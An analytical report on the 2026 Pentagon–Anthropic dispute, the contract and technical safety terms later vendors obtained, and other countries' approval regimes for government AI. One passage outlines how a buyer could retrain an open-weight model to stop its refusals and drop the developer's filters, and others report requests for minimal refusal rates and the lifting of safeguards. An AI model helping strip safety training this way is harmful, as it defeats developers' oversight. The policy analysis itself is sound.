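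The cost to contractors is just as uncertain. In March, hundreds of companies that did business with both Anthropic and the Pentagon did not know whether they would have to choose between them, according to Axios' *Luckey says Pentagon could have been "more forceful" against Anthropic* (2026). Microsoft asked for a pause to avoid hampering soldiers. Some of these companies must have spent money preparing for a broader ban than the one the government later defended in court.

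Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok "way faster than both of them". Reuters' sources had said in March that Claude was superior. Opinions could have changed in six months because the rival models had improved. The department also had little reason to install new versions of Claude while phasing it out, so users may have been comparing the latest ChatGPT with an old version of Claude.

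The benchmarks that Michael mentioned in May would be better evidence than either side's impressions, particularly if they cover refusals. When the Pentagon replaced Claude with several other models, it also replaced one set of trained values with several others. Users' comments about speed and which model they prefer are weak evidence of what changed.

One official, who pays for Claude at home, told Vincent that they could get as much done in 20 minutes with it as in four hours on government systems. The official was comparing Claude with GenAI.mil, the department's unclassified AI platform, where they could not build agents or connect the AI to an inbox. Claude would be much less useful under the same restrictions, so the twelvefold difference is probably due more to the platform than to the models.

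The switch left the department with a lasting benefit, which is a wider range of suppliers. It now uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with open-weight ones such as Nvidia's Nemotron, according to Stan. Michael said that relying on a single model had been a mistake "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic". He would therefore have wanted some of the spending on the switch anyway, and the next supplier should be cheaper to remove.

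### Did capability protect Anthropic better than accreditation?

The Pentagon remained interested in Anthropic after the ban. Michael called the company's Mythos model a "national security moment", Stocktwits reported. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, has reportedly used Mythos. This is hard to reconcile with the official's statement in October that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products. The agency may have stopped using Mythos by then, or the official may have meant only Claude.

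The rest of the administration was divided. In early September, a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the ban despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). The following month, GSA expanded its own agreement with Anthropic.

Officials removed Claude even though analysts depended on it, but they wanted Mythos, which was new. The most likely reason is that Claude had several adequate substitutes by the summer, while Mythos may have had none, at least in April. Davies's exemption rule also depended on whether substitutes were available. Accreditation could help Anthropic under that rule only while its rivals lacked approval, and they gained it within months.

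A lead in capability can disappear just as quickly, when a competitor releases its next model. Mythos is also a poor test of whether capability protects a safety constraint. Finding flaws in software does not require mass surveillance of Americans or autonomous weapons, so Anthropic's limits on those two uses restricted the agency's work little or not at all. In the bargaining model, q was large and c was close to zero, so the two sides had no reason to dispute the limits.

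A real test would need a model with no close rival and an agency that wanted to use it for something its developer forbids. Claude was fairly close to that position in February 2026, and Hegseth still ordered his department to stop using it.

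## What safety terms did the replacement vendors obtain?

The companies that replaced Anthropic on classified networks all agreed to let the Pentagon use their technology for lawful purposes. OpenAI still got a limit on surveillance that seems to go further than the law, and says it kept control of the filters around its models. Google got weaker wording. Neither xAI nor the Pentagon has made public any limits in xAI's agreement.

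### The May 2026 agreements

On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. SpaceX was included because it now owns xAI, the developer of Grok. The announcement, the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, describes the permitted use as "lawful operational use" and gives no contract terms. In a letter to Hegseth that July, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) asked whether all eight companies had the same terms, and whether the department had made any of them an offer it did not make to Anthropic.

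Of the eight companies, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX supply closed models, which customers can use but not download. NVIDIA and Reflection are included for open-weight models, and Microsoft, AWS and Oracle mainly provide clouds that can run other developers' models. Emil Michael said the department wanted "multiple different paths with open source and proprietary", DefenseScoop reported.

The companies "will provide resources to deploy" their products at IL6 and IL7, according to the announcement, but none of these agreements is an accreditation. DefenseScoop could not find out which companies already had approval to deploy at those levels. They were probably at very different stages. Microsoft and Google had held approval to offer AI models at secret level since 2025, and Michael said in May that models from xAI and OpenAI were already in use. Reflection had not publicly released a model by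 the time Warren wrote to Hegseth in July.

The gap between agreement and approval is easier to see on GenAI.mil, the department's platform for unclassified work. When it opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, officials said ChatGPT, Grok and Claude would soon follow. According to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026), ChatGPT and Grok arrived on August 31, 2026, after clearing IL5. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that ChatGPT had gone through months of security testing.

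A new vendor therefore usually settles its terms before many people at the department depend on its model, so lock-in gives it little bargaining power. In February 2026, however, OpenAI had a different advantage, because the Pentagon was about to lose Claude and needed a replacement.

### OpenAI's first terms

On February 23, sources described OpenAI as "not close" to a deal for classified work, although the Pentagon had just approached it with new urgency, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). The two sides reportedly reached a deal on February 27, the day Trump and Hegseth cut off Anthropic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the deal "definitely rushed".

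The next day OpenAI published extracts from the contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), along with three "red lines". These ruled out using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. The restrictions in the contract language are narrower than these red lines.

The OpenAI clause begins by allowing the department to use the system "for all lawful purposes". It then bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". This restriction applies only where another rule already requires human control. Warren notes that no law prohibits the department from using lethal autonomous weapons. The main policy, Directive 3000.09, requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over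 the use of force", and officials decide which levels are appropriate. If they approved a weapon that picks its own targets, the clause would not stop OpenAI's model from directing it.

The clause on high-stakes decisions has the same structure, covering only decisions that those rules already require a human to approve. The first surveillance terms prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, "as consistent with" a list of existing laws and orders. An intelligence office that had lawfully bought the location records of a million Americans could have argued that its work was constrained and consistent with those laws.

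OpenAI says the contract fixes today's rules in place, so its limits would survive if the department later loosened its policy. The published text only partly supports this. It cites the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 by date, but in a sentence about testing. The sentence on human control has no date, and a government lawyer could argue that it refers to whatever policy is in force at the time. An unpublished clause may settle the point.

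So the first terms forbade almost nothing that the law and the department's own policies allowed. They might still have been useful, because they made a public duty a contractual obligation to OpenAI as well, and the company says it could terminate the contract over a breach. But it would first have to learn of the breach and then be confident enough in its reading of the clause to risk a lawsuit.

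### The surveillance wording of March 2

Critics quickly pointed out these gaps, and some people at OpenAI agreed. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, wrote that the original language "left legitimate questions unanswered", especially about new ways AI could make legal surveillance possible, as TechRadar reported. On March 2 OpenAI announced two additions.

Under the main term, the system "shall not be intentionally used" for domestic surveillance of Americans. Under the other, the department "understands" this restriction to prohibit deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring of Americans, including through the purchase or use of "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

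This term does seem to forbid something lawful. If the intelligence office used OpenAI's model to turn its million location records into a profile of each person, the office would be deliberately tracking Americans with purchased data. It could no longer defend this by saying that buying the data was legal.

The wording has weaknesses, though. The main clause starts with "Consistent with applicable laws", which a government lawyer could read as limiting the ban to surveillance that is already illegal. That reading is strained, because it would leave the mention of purchased data with very little effect, and courts usually try to give every part of a contract some effect. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" are a bigger problem. If the office searched the same records for one foreign suspect and learned a good deal about the Americans the suspect had met, it could call that incidental.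 It might also argue that a single search for every phone near a protest is not "tracking" or "monitoring", since both words suggest watching someone over time.

OpenAI also announced that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use its services without a new agreement. It said the department had "affirmed" this but did not publish a clause. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's head of national security partnerships said the contract does not cover intelligence work under Title 50, the part of US law that generally governs covert action and intelligence gathering. Yet the first terms set conditions for "intelligence activities", so the contract presumably covers some intelligence work, perhaps in support of military operations. The Intercept (2026) wrote that the company's "muddled messaging" that week had only raised more questions.

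The amendment is surprising because, three days after Hegseth cut off Anthropic for insisting on limits that included a ban on mass surveillance, his department accepted a surveillance limit from OpenAI. One possible reason is that OpenAI had already agreed to "all lawful purposes" and presented the addition as a clarification. OpenAI says the department considered mass domestic surveillance illegal anyway. If so, the Pentagon could accept the wording without conceding that a vendor may forbid a lawful use. The odd phrase "the Department understands" fits this explanation. The other likely reason is that officials could not risk losing a second supplier in the same week.

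### Did OpenAI have more guardrails?

OpenAI claimed that its deal had "more guardrails than any previous agreement for classified AI deployments, including Anthropic's". The claim rests mostly on how OpenAI delivers the model.

The Pentagon gets the model only through a cloud, where OpenAI runs what it calls the "safety stack". This includes classifiers, programs that check for forbidden uses. The company says it can update these itself and keeps "full discretion" over them. It won't supply a model without safety training or install one on "edge devices" (hardware in the field, such as drones). Engineers with security clearances help the government use the system, and cleared safety researchers are also supposed to be involved.

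If OpenAI's own description is accurate, the company has much more technical control than Anthropic had. Claude Gov's monitor could only record a risk score, which Anthropic never saw. If an analyst asked for files on thousands of law-abiding Americans, OpenAI's classifier could block the request, and an OpenAI employee might look into it. But nobody outside the two organisations can check what the classifiers detect.

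The comparison of contract terms mostly favours Anthropic. Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* explains that Anthropic wanted to ban two uses, one in surveillance and one in weapons, even where they were legal, while OpenAI accepted any use that law and policy allow. The March wording narrowed that difference on surveillance but not on weapons.

OpenAI argues that cloud-only delivery rules out fully autonomous weapons because they need a model on board. This argument is convincing for a drone that has to keep working when the enemy jams its radio link. It is less convincing for a weapon that stays connected, because a model in a data center could choose a target and send the coordinates. Cloud-only delivery would not prevent that, though OpenAI's classifiers might.

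The deal also leaves open what happens when a filter blocks a lawful request. The department could point to its right to use the system for all lawful purposes, and OpenAI could point to its discretion over the safety stack. None of the clauses OpenAI published grants that discretion or settles which right prevails.

Any safety terms that OpenAI obtained may be in a part of its contract that the government has withheld. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages that the news site obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. The government redacted the whole "System Oversight" section of an OpenAI amendment dated February 27. The same amendment provides for OpenAI engineers to work in "warfighting support settings", including the commands that run military operations. They would be well placed to notice misuse,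 but their job is to help the military use the system, and secrecy rules might prevent them from telling most of their colleagues what they saw.

### The request for "minimal refusal rates"

The Pentagon had also tried to reduce the model's trained refusals, which an "any lawful use" term does not target. In an updated contract labelled P00003, one of the released documents, it requested a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates", according to *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026).

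OpenAI says the document was an early draft, and that it rejected the language and the department agreed to remove it. The Pentagon also says the language is not in the final contract. The evidence is mixed. The Intercept asked only for final contracts, and none of the released papers is marked as a draft. Another document, which both sides signed on February 6, indicates that OpenAI accepted a version of P00003 that day. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the version with the clause was the signed one, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after Biddle contacted OpenAI.

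A clerical mistake is quite possible, since successive versions of an amendment can carry the same number. If OpenAI's account is right, the company got the Pentagon to drop a demand about the model's behaviour a few weeks before Hegseth's ultimatum to Anthropic. That concession would be more useful than most of the wording OpenAI published. Even so, the document shows that at least some officials wanted to change the model's dispositions as well as the developer's terms.

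### xAI and Google

xAI seems to have accepted the Pentagon's standard without much argument. A source identified it as the developer that was "ok with 'all lawful use' at any classification level", according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). A defense official confirmed a few days later that it had signed an agreement for classified systems. The text is not public. xAI was also bidding in a Pentagon contest for autonomous drone software, so it may not have wanted a limit on weapons.

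The public version of Grok refused many of the veterans' questions described earlier, so the model may still refuse some requests unless xAI supplies the military with a different one.

Google signed its deal on the afternoon of April 27, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The deal amended Google's existing Pentagon contract and lets the department's software send requests to Google's models on classified networks. The Next Web reported that more than 580 Google employees had signed a letter, made public that day, urging the company to refuse such an arrangement.

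The best account of the terms of Google's contract comes from the news site The Information, which reported parts of it. In those parts, the two sides agree that domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons are not intended uses of the system, and that it "should not be used for" either "without appropriate human oversight and control". Google has no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", according to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*.

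This is weaker than OpenAI's language. "Should not" expresses an expectation, whereas OpenAI's surveillance clause uses "shall not". The condition about human oversight seems to apply to surveillance as well as weapons, so if an officer supervised the profiling of a million Americans and reviewed the results, the department could say that it had met the condition. If Google objected that the oversight was inadequate, the clause on vetoes would let officials go ahead as long as the work was lawful.

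Google also agreed to help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks, while OpenAI says it makes those decisions itself. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) quotes Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, who called the contract's limits "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". A Google spokesperson said the company remained committed to the consensus that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Turner's description fits the reported clauses better, though other parts of the contract might strengthen them.

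Google may have had less room to bargain than OpenAI did. By late April the Pentagon had deals with two other developers and had publicly punished Anthropic for refusing its terms. Fortune (2026) observed that Google could now argue that turning down such terms would bring significant legal and business risks. This fits the idea that the punishment deterred other developers from refusing, but Google was in talks before it happened and might have signed the same deal anyway. A developer that can't get a limit into a contract can still decline to bid for particular work, and Google reportedly withdrew from a drone-swarm contest around the same time.

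### Did three companies lift their safeguards on unclassified systems?

Axios reported on February 19 that OpenAI, Google and xAI had "lifted their ordinary safeguards" as part of agreements for unclassified military systems. This suggests that all three had removed protections from their models before the classified talks began. Axios gave no source for the statement and did not say which safeguards were lifted.

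Other evidence suggests that OpenAI, at least, probably did not remove all its safeguards. The company wrote nine days later that it was and remained "unwilling to remove key technical safeguards" for national security work, though it may have removed safeguards it did not consider key. The Pentagon also asked for minimal refusal rates in a draft from about February, which it would have had little reason to do if OpenAI's model had already stopped refusing.

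Axios also described all three models as available on unclassified systems at the time, but ChatGPT and Grok did not reach GenAI.mil until the end of August. The statement may be true of some other systems, since the Pentagon could already get OpenAI's models through Microsoft's government cloud, or the reporters may have counted a model as available once an agreement was signed.

It seems most plausible that the companies relaxed their usage policies for government users, and perhaps some of the filters, without retraining the models. This probably changed little for unclassified work. One of Axios' sources said staff doing that work would use the models to make PowerPoint slides, not to build autonomous weapons.

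### Open-weight models

The developer of a closed model keeps some control over it even when the customer has generous terms. OpenAI can update a classifier, and customers have to ask Google to change its filters. The buyer of an open-weight model has a copy of the weights and can do what it likes with them.

An agency or integrator that disliked a model's refusals might collect several thousand military questions, write a direct answer to each, and train the model further on these examples. It would then test the new version on questions it had held back from training, and repeat the process if the model still refused too many. The developer would not be involved and might never find out. The agency could also leave out any filter the developer supplied with the model, because the filter would be ordinary software.

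After that, only the licence restricts the agency's use. As with a usage policy on an isolated network, the developer can't see a breach. No technical safeguard enforces the licence, and the developer can't withdraw the model or make the agency accept a corrected one. The "lawful operational use" agreement might also override any restriction in the licence. Neither NVIDIA nor Reflection, which DW describes as a startup making open-source AI, has published its agreement with the Pentagon.

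Retraining doesn't remove all of a developer's influence. If the agency trains the model to stop refusing requests about weapons, the model will probably keep most of its other dispositions, such as its leanings on foreign policy, because nobody has tried to change them. The agency can also make the model more cautious. For example, it could train the model to decline any request for profiles of Americans, and no vendor could later undo that with an update.

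Open-weight models appeal to the Pentagon because no supplier can take them away. The department can keep using the same version for years on any approved hardware. OpenAI has released open-weight models too, and AWS has approval to offer them at IL5. The department could in principle run one of those on a drone, which OpenAI's cloud-only agreement would not allow for its main models.

The same problem can arise when a host supplies a closed model. Microsoft has its own agreement with the Pentagon and offers OpenAI's models on classified clouds. It is unclear whether the surveillance wording OpenAI negotiated applies to a command that gets a GPT model from Microsoft.

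### The terms compared

The table includes Anthropic's position before the ban for comparison. Both sides must agree to change a contract, so the last column covers only the technical limits.

| Vendor | Route to classified networks | Contractual limits | Technical limits | Who can change the technical limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, before the ban | Palantir's platform on AWS | No mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, even if lawful | Training; a monitor that records but cannot block | Anthropic, by supplying a new model that the Pentagon agrees to install |
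| OpenAI | Cloud only | Lawful use; no intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data; human control of weapons where law or policy requires it | Training; classifiers that OpenAI runs | OpenAI, by its own account |
| Google | Access through an API on classified networks | Lawful use; "should not" wording on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons; no veto | Training; safety settings and filters | Google, which must help adjust settings and filters at the government's request |
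| xAI (SpaceX) | Direct agreement | Lawful use; no others made public | Training; other safeguards unknown | Unclear |
| NVIDIA | Open-weight models | Lawful use; any limits in the licence | Training, until someone retrains the model | Whoever holds the weights |
| Reflection | Open-weight models, none public by July 2026 | Lawful use; any limits in the licence | Unknown | Whoever holds the weights |
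| Microsoft, AWS, Oracle | Their own clouds | Lawful use; other terms undisclosed | Depend on the model and the host's filters | The host and the model's developer |

The rows for Google and xAI are the most likely to need correcting, because in September The Intercept was still waiting for the government to release the two companies' classified-network contracts. The companies' earlier papers contain no section on oversight like the one in OpenAI's amendment, but they predate the classified deals.

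## How do other countries decide which models their governments may use?

American agencies get most of their information about a model's values from its developer, and they argue over safety constraints in contracts. China tests a model's answers before the public can use it. France checks whether a foreign government could access the data. Australia and the United Kingdom check security and leave each department to accept the risk.

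### China tests the answers

A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public generally has to file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The requirement covers generative AI services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, according to the Guangzhou municipal government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for local companies. The company applies to the regulator's local office, which forwards the application to the national office. An app that only calls a model already on file needs a simpler local registration.

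The rules behind this system date from 2023. Article 4 requires services to uphold "core socialist values", as Tech Jack Solutions, a compliance website, notes. The phrase refers to the Communist Party's list of twelve values, which includes patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. Engineers would struggle to apply that list directly, but a national standard that took effect in November 2025 turns it into a test.

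The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) lists 31 risks, the first eight under the heading of violating core socialist values. These eight include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image and encouraging separatism, but also promoting terrorism, ethnic hatred and pornography. Nine more are kinds of discrimination. The rest include risks to trade secrets and privacy, and unreliable medical information. Western developers train their models to avoid many of the same things, so only part of the list is specific to China.

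The standard sets three tests of what the model writes:

| Test | Smallest allowed question bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the answers free of the 31 risks? | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% |
| Does the model refuse what it should? | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Does it answer what it should? | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

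A model can therefore give 100 unacceptable answers in a sample of 1,000 and still pass. The third test stops a developer from passing the other two with a model that refuses anything sensitive. Its questions must cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. If someone asks how China chooses its leaders, the model is supposed to answer without refusing or harming the national image. This gives the state more influence over what people read than a list of banned topics would.

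The 90 percent mark applies to the model's original output, before any other software processes it. A developer can't meet it by putting a filter around an unsuitable model, so it has to train the model to comply. The standard also requires filters, with a library of at least 10,000 keywords that the company updates every week. If more than 5 percent of a sample from one source of training data is "illegal and unhealthy", the company may not use that source. Companies must also have a procedure for reassessing a model after an important update, whereas FedRAMP's rules on changes don't seem to cover refusals.

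It is harder to say how strictly officials apply all this. The standard is a recommendation, its test methods are for reference, and Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft it. The Georgetown University centre that translated it says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given how fiercely Chinese developers compete. But the regulator does act against products that break its rules. It dealt with more than 14,000 in the first phase of a 2026 campaign, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a digest by the law firm Merits & Tree.

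### Many models pass

By March 31, 2025, companies had filed 346 services, including DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot, according to China Daily's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025). By October 31, 2026, the total had reached 1,245, and another 955 apps had been registered locally, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). FedRAMP's Marketplace lists fewer than half as many cloud services of all kinds.

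The process is also fairly quick. In February 2026, Beijing officials said they had cut the average filing time from four months to two by giving companies individual guidance (GMT8 Press, *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months*, 2026). Beijing had 216 filed models by then, more than anywhere else in China, so its officials have more experience with filings than most.

An office in China can choose from hundreds of products and replace one without waiting for another to be approved, so a test of values need not limit buyers to one or two suppliers. But every product on the list had to meet the same political requirements, so changing supplier won't get the office a model that treats Taiwan's status as an open question. The number of services also overstates the number of independent models, because many companies probably build on the same few open-weight ones.

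The test does not formally exclude foreign companies. Apple got approval for its AI service in July 2026, reportedly with Baidu and Alibaba as partners and the help of Chinese models (Tate, 2026, *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China*). OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their chatbots in mainland China, and either would presumably have to retrain its model to pass.

### Extra rules for Chinese officials

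In October 2025, the regulator and China's main planning agency issued further rules for government offices. For common work such as drafting documents or answering the public's questions, offices should use only filed models already tested in the market, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025). For specialised work, such as helping law enforcement staff or predicting market risks, they may train a model on their own data.

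Under China's guidelines, a county office that wants a chatbot to sort residents' complaints should in principle use a model that the government above it already runs. Before the guidelines, provincial and local governments had deployed more than 50 large models, according to the English summary of *Research Report on Governance Modernization in the Digital Age* by CAICT, a state-run think tank. Provinces can host models centrally and share them with the cities and counties below. Sharing saves money, but it means one provincial decision can determine which model dozens of counties use. The guidelines don't specify how the province should choose that model.

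They add another check on values by telling departments to draw on the news media's experience of content review when approving training data for government models. China's main news organisations belong to the state or the Party, so this involves the people who vet the news in training the government's AI.

Filing does not clear a model for classified work. Officials must keep state secrets out of unclassified models, and the national secrecy authority controls the use of AI on classified systems. China, like the United States, therefore has a separate approval process for classified data, but the guidelines do not describe the test or list which models have passed it.

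### France asks whose law applies

French reviewers examine the cloud that a model runs on. ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, awards a qualification called SecNumCloud to cloud services that meet its rules on security and on independence from non-European law. The independence rules exist because a government can order a company under its jurisdiction to hand over data, even if the servers are in another country. For example, the United States can legally order an American company to hand over data from its data center outside Paris, however secure the building is.

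Authorised firms such as LSTI evaluate the provider, and ANSSI decides whether to grant the SecNumCloud qualification. LSTI's *What is the SecNumCloud Qualification?* describes technical, organisational and legal requirements that build on ISO 27001, an international security standard. Cloud Temple, a French cloud company, says the process is long and takes considerable money and staff. The process doesn't seem to have a standard duration.

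American technology can still be approved if another company runs it. On December 17, 2025, ANSSI qualified a cloud service from S3NS, a subsidiary of the French defense company Thales that partners with Google Cloud. ANSSI's *Décision de qualification d'un service* (2025) attests that the service protects customers from non-European law, and is valid for three years. S3NS controls the operations, the storage and access to the data, and can inspect Google's source code, according to Thales' *S3NS receives SecNumCloud qualification*. Orange and Capgemini planned a similar arrangement for Microsoft's services, called Bleu, and expected approval in the first half of 2026, according to ActuIA's *Orange Business obtains SecNumCloud security visa for its Cloud Avenue SecNum offering*.

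The rule favours domestic clouds, such as OVHcloud and Outscale, and American ones that accept a French operator. It excludes American companies that insist on running their own services, however secure those services are.

The qualification became much more important in April 2026. A decree that month put into effect a 2024 law on the state's most sensitive data, which covers data that private cloud companies process for government bodies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Decree No. 2026-272 on sensitive data protection in cloud services*. The state must now use qualified clouds for some of this data, according to LSTI's *SecNumCloud, one of Europe's most demanding security standards*.

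The French government has also considered lock-in. In February 2026 the prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, told officials buying technology to make digital sovereignty their second priority, after performance. A summary on Mondaq, a legal news site, lists three parts to his definition: immunity from foreign laws that apply beyond their own borders, French or European control of key technologies, and the ability to replace a component. SecNumCloud requires a contract clause that lets customers recover all their data, according to a document from the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament. This makes it easier to switch suppliers, but customers would still have to retest their prompts.

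### Mistral and the French armed forces

Mistral, a Paris company, is the obvious beneficiary of such a policy. Its assistant and some of its models are available on Outscale's qualified cloud, according to Deun's *OUTSCALE enriches its offering with Mistral Embed & Mistral Medium*, written for Outscale. The French Ministry of the Economy's *Convention de délégation de gestion* (2025) states that civilian departments also agreed to test Mistral's proprietary models in digital products until June 2026.

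France's armed forces ministry went further and signed a three-year framework agreement with Mistral in December 2025. The agreement gives the armed forces, the atomic energy commission and other public bodies access to Mistral's models and software, according to The Star's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (2026). AMIAD, the ministry's AI agency, is in charge of it. AMIAD and Mistral are also researching robotics and embedded systems together, according to Mistral AI's *Through AMIAD, the French Ministry of Defense is advancing research with Mistral* (2026).

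SecNumCloud probably had little to do with the military agreement. Army Recognition's *France Deploys Mistral AI Across Military to Accelerate Operational Decision-Making* reports that the agreement focuses on deployment on the ministry's own premises and private clouds, and the ministry has a classified supercomputer for AI. A model running on the ministry's own machines does not need a qualified commercial host. The qualification matters more to a civilian office that rents its computing, or a military office that wants to rent it.

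Army Recognition argues that a French supplier gives the ministry more control over how the model behaves. This is plausible if the ministry can get custom versions or help with retraining, and the joint research suggests a close relationship. But French ownership doesn't indicate what a model refuses or how well it handles military questions. Mistral's models did poorly in the law-of-war and conflict-resolution tests described earlier, but those results are weak evidence about the versions the ministry uses, so the ministry has good reason to run its own tests.

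France also risks replacing one dependence with another. If officials insist on a French developer and only Mistral makes models good enough for the job, Mistral could be in a stronger position than Anthropic was at the Pentagon. Published accounts of the agreement do not mention any limits on use, so it is unclear whether Mistral has asked for them.

### Australia and the United Kingdom leave it to departments

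Australia's system looks most like the American one. Under the Infosec Registered Assessors Program (IRAP), the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency, endorses independent assessors, who check a system against the government's security manual and write a report. They leave approval to each agency, where an official reads the report and decides whether to accept the risk, much as an American official does in granting an ATO.

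Australia abolished its central list of certified clouds in 2020, so it has no real equivalent of a FedRAMP certification. Cloud services should be reassessed at least every two years. A product counts as "IRAP assessed" once somebody has examined it at a given level, even if the report is poor. Microsoft had its Azure OpenAI Service assessed in 2024 at PROTECTED, the level just below secret, so OpenAI's models reached government through a large host's assessment, as they did in the United States.

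IRAP does not test a model's values or exclude foreign suppliers, but the Australian government can exclude suppliers by other means. In February 2025 it ordered departments to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems because of the security risk. China had approved DeepSeek under its own rules. Australia was worried about where the data might go and who could demand it, and France has much the same worry about American cloud services.

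The United Kingdom's system is even less centralised. It ended central accreditation of cloud services in 2014. The National Cyber Security Centre now publishes principles for cloud security, suppliers explain how they meet them, and each department decides whether the explanation is good enough. Departments don't have to follow each other's decisions, so a keen one can adopt a product as fast as its own security staff allow, while a cautious one can take a year over it.

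The British government has also signed memorandums of understanding directly with AI companies, with Anthropic in February 2025 and OpenAI that July. They cover possible uses of AI in public services and cooperation on security research. The memorandums are not legally binding and do not replace a purchase contract or a security review. In October 2025 the Ministry of Justice arranged access to ChatGPT for about 2,500 staff, and OpenAI said it would let British business customers keep their data in the UK.

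Britain's AI Security Institute has tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release, looking for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards. But it doesn't certify models, and government departments don't need its approval to buy one.

### Nationality, security or values?

| Country | What the main rule tests | Who decides | Time | What has passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | The model's answers, training data and safeguards | The internet regulator | About two months in Beijing | 1,245 services, including DeepSeek and Ernie Bot |
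| France | The cloud's security and freedom from non-European law | ANSSI | No standard period; valid for three years | Clouds from OVHcloud, Outscale and S3NS, among others |
| Australia | The system's security | Each agency, after an IRAP assessment | Varies; clouds reassessed every two years | Azure OpenAI Service, assessed at PROTECTED |
| United Kingdom | The system's security | Each department | Varies by department | No central list |

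Only China selects models directly for their values. Its rule also disadvantages foreign developers, since few would train a model to meet its political requirements just to enter one market. France selects for legal control, which is close to selecting for nationality but not the same, since the S3NS cloud runs on Google's technology. Australia and the United Kingdom select for security in their ordinary reviews. Australia's order on DeepSeek shows how quickly a government can add a nationality test.

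The American system is therefore unusual mainly in its scale and paperwork. The security reviews in France, Australia and the United Kingdom don't assess a model's values either. China does assess them, but most democracies would not want to copy its approach, because the officials who approve the government's models also decide what chatbots outside government may say. A government could avoid that problem by testing only the models it buys and publishing the test questions.

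### What can a small state ask for?

In France, Google gave Thales access to its source code, which Thales describes as rare for a cloud provider, and also gave up day-to-day control. Google had a strong reason to agree, because its cloud could not have qualified otherwise and the French state is a large customer. China's market is even bigger, and Apple was apparently willing to change its suppliers to enter it.

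A country with 20,000 civil servants has much less to offer. In the bargaining model, v (what the contract is worth to the developer) is small, so threatening to buy elsewhere gives the country little leverage. If it asked OpenAI or Anthropic for a version trained to its own preferences, the company would probably decline, since another version means more testing and maintenance for very little revenue. Even the United Kingdom's memorandums with the two companies are not binding. Getting a company to keep data in the country is easier, but this wasn't a special concession to the British state, since OpenAI offered it to British businesses too.

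The British case suggests one way a government can get more from a developer than an ordinary customer does. The AI Security Institute has had early access to models because its researchers can find problems that the developers want to know about. A small state with good specialists could offer something similar in a narrower field, such as testing in a language that the developer's staff don't speak. The developer would then listen to its concerns, but would still decide what to change.

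It could also share the cost of bargaining with its neighbours. Other European governments may be able to buy from S3NS on the terms Thales has already obtained, without negotiating with Google themselves. Or they could write a joint contract to make v large enough to matter.

If no vendor will agree to a state's terms, the state can run and retrain an open-weight model. For example, officials might want a model that answers in the national language and describes a border dispute without taking the neighbour's side. They could retrain one using the method described earlier for military refusals, but they would need engineers and computing power, and would probably have to accept a weaker model than the best closed ones.

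Testing costs less than any of these. China's standard requires a bank of at least 2,000 questions on content and 1,000 on refusals, which a small team could write in a few months. A state could use the same method with its own questions to compare closed models before buying one. It couldn't make a vendor change the model's answers, but it could choose the model that gave the fewest answers it disliked.

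## Would looser lock-in help developers keep safety constraints?

If AI models were easier to replace, agencies would depend less on any one vendor, but they could also more easily drop a developer whose limits they disliked. Under the bargaining condition, an agency accepts a constraint only while leaving would be worse for it than staying. Most of the US government's remedies for lock-in make leaving easier. Running several models side by side can also make the constraint less of a burden, because staff can send a forbidden task to another model and keep the first one for everything else. The developer then keeps its limit and its customer, but another model does the forbidden task.

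### What agencies must put in their contracts

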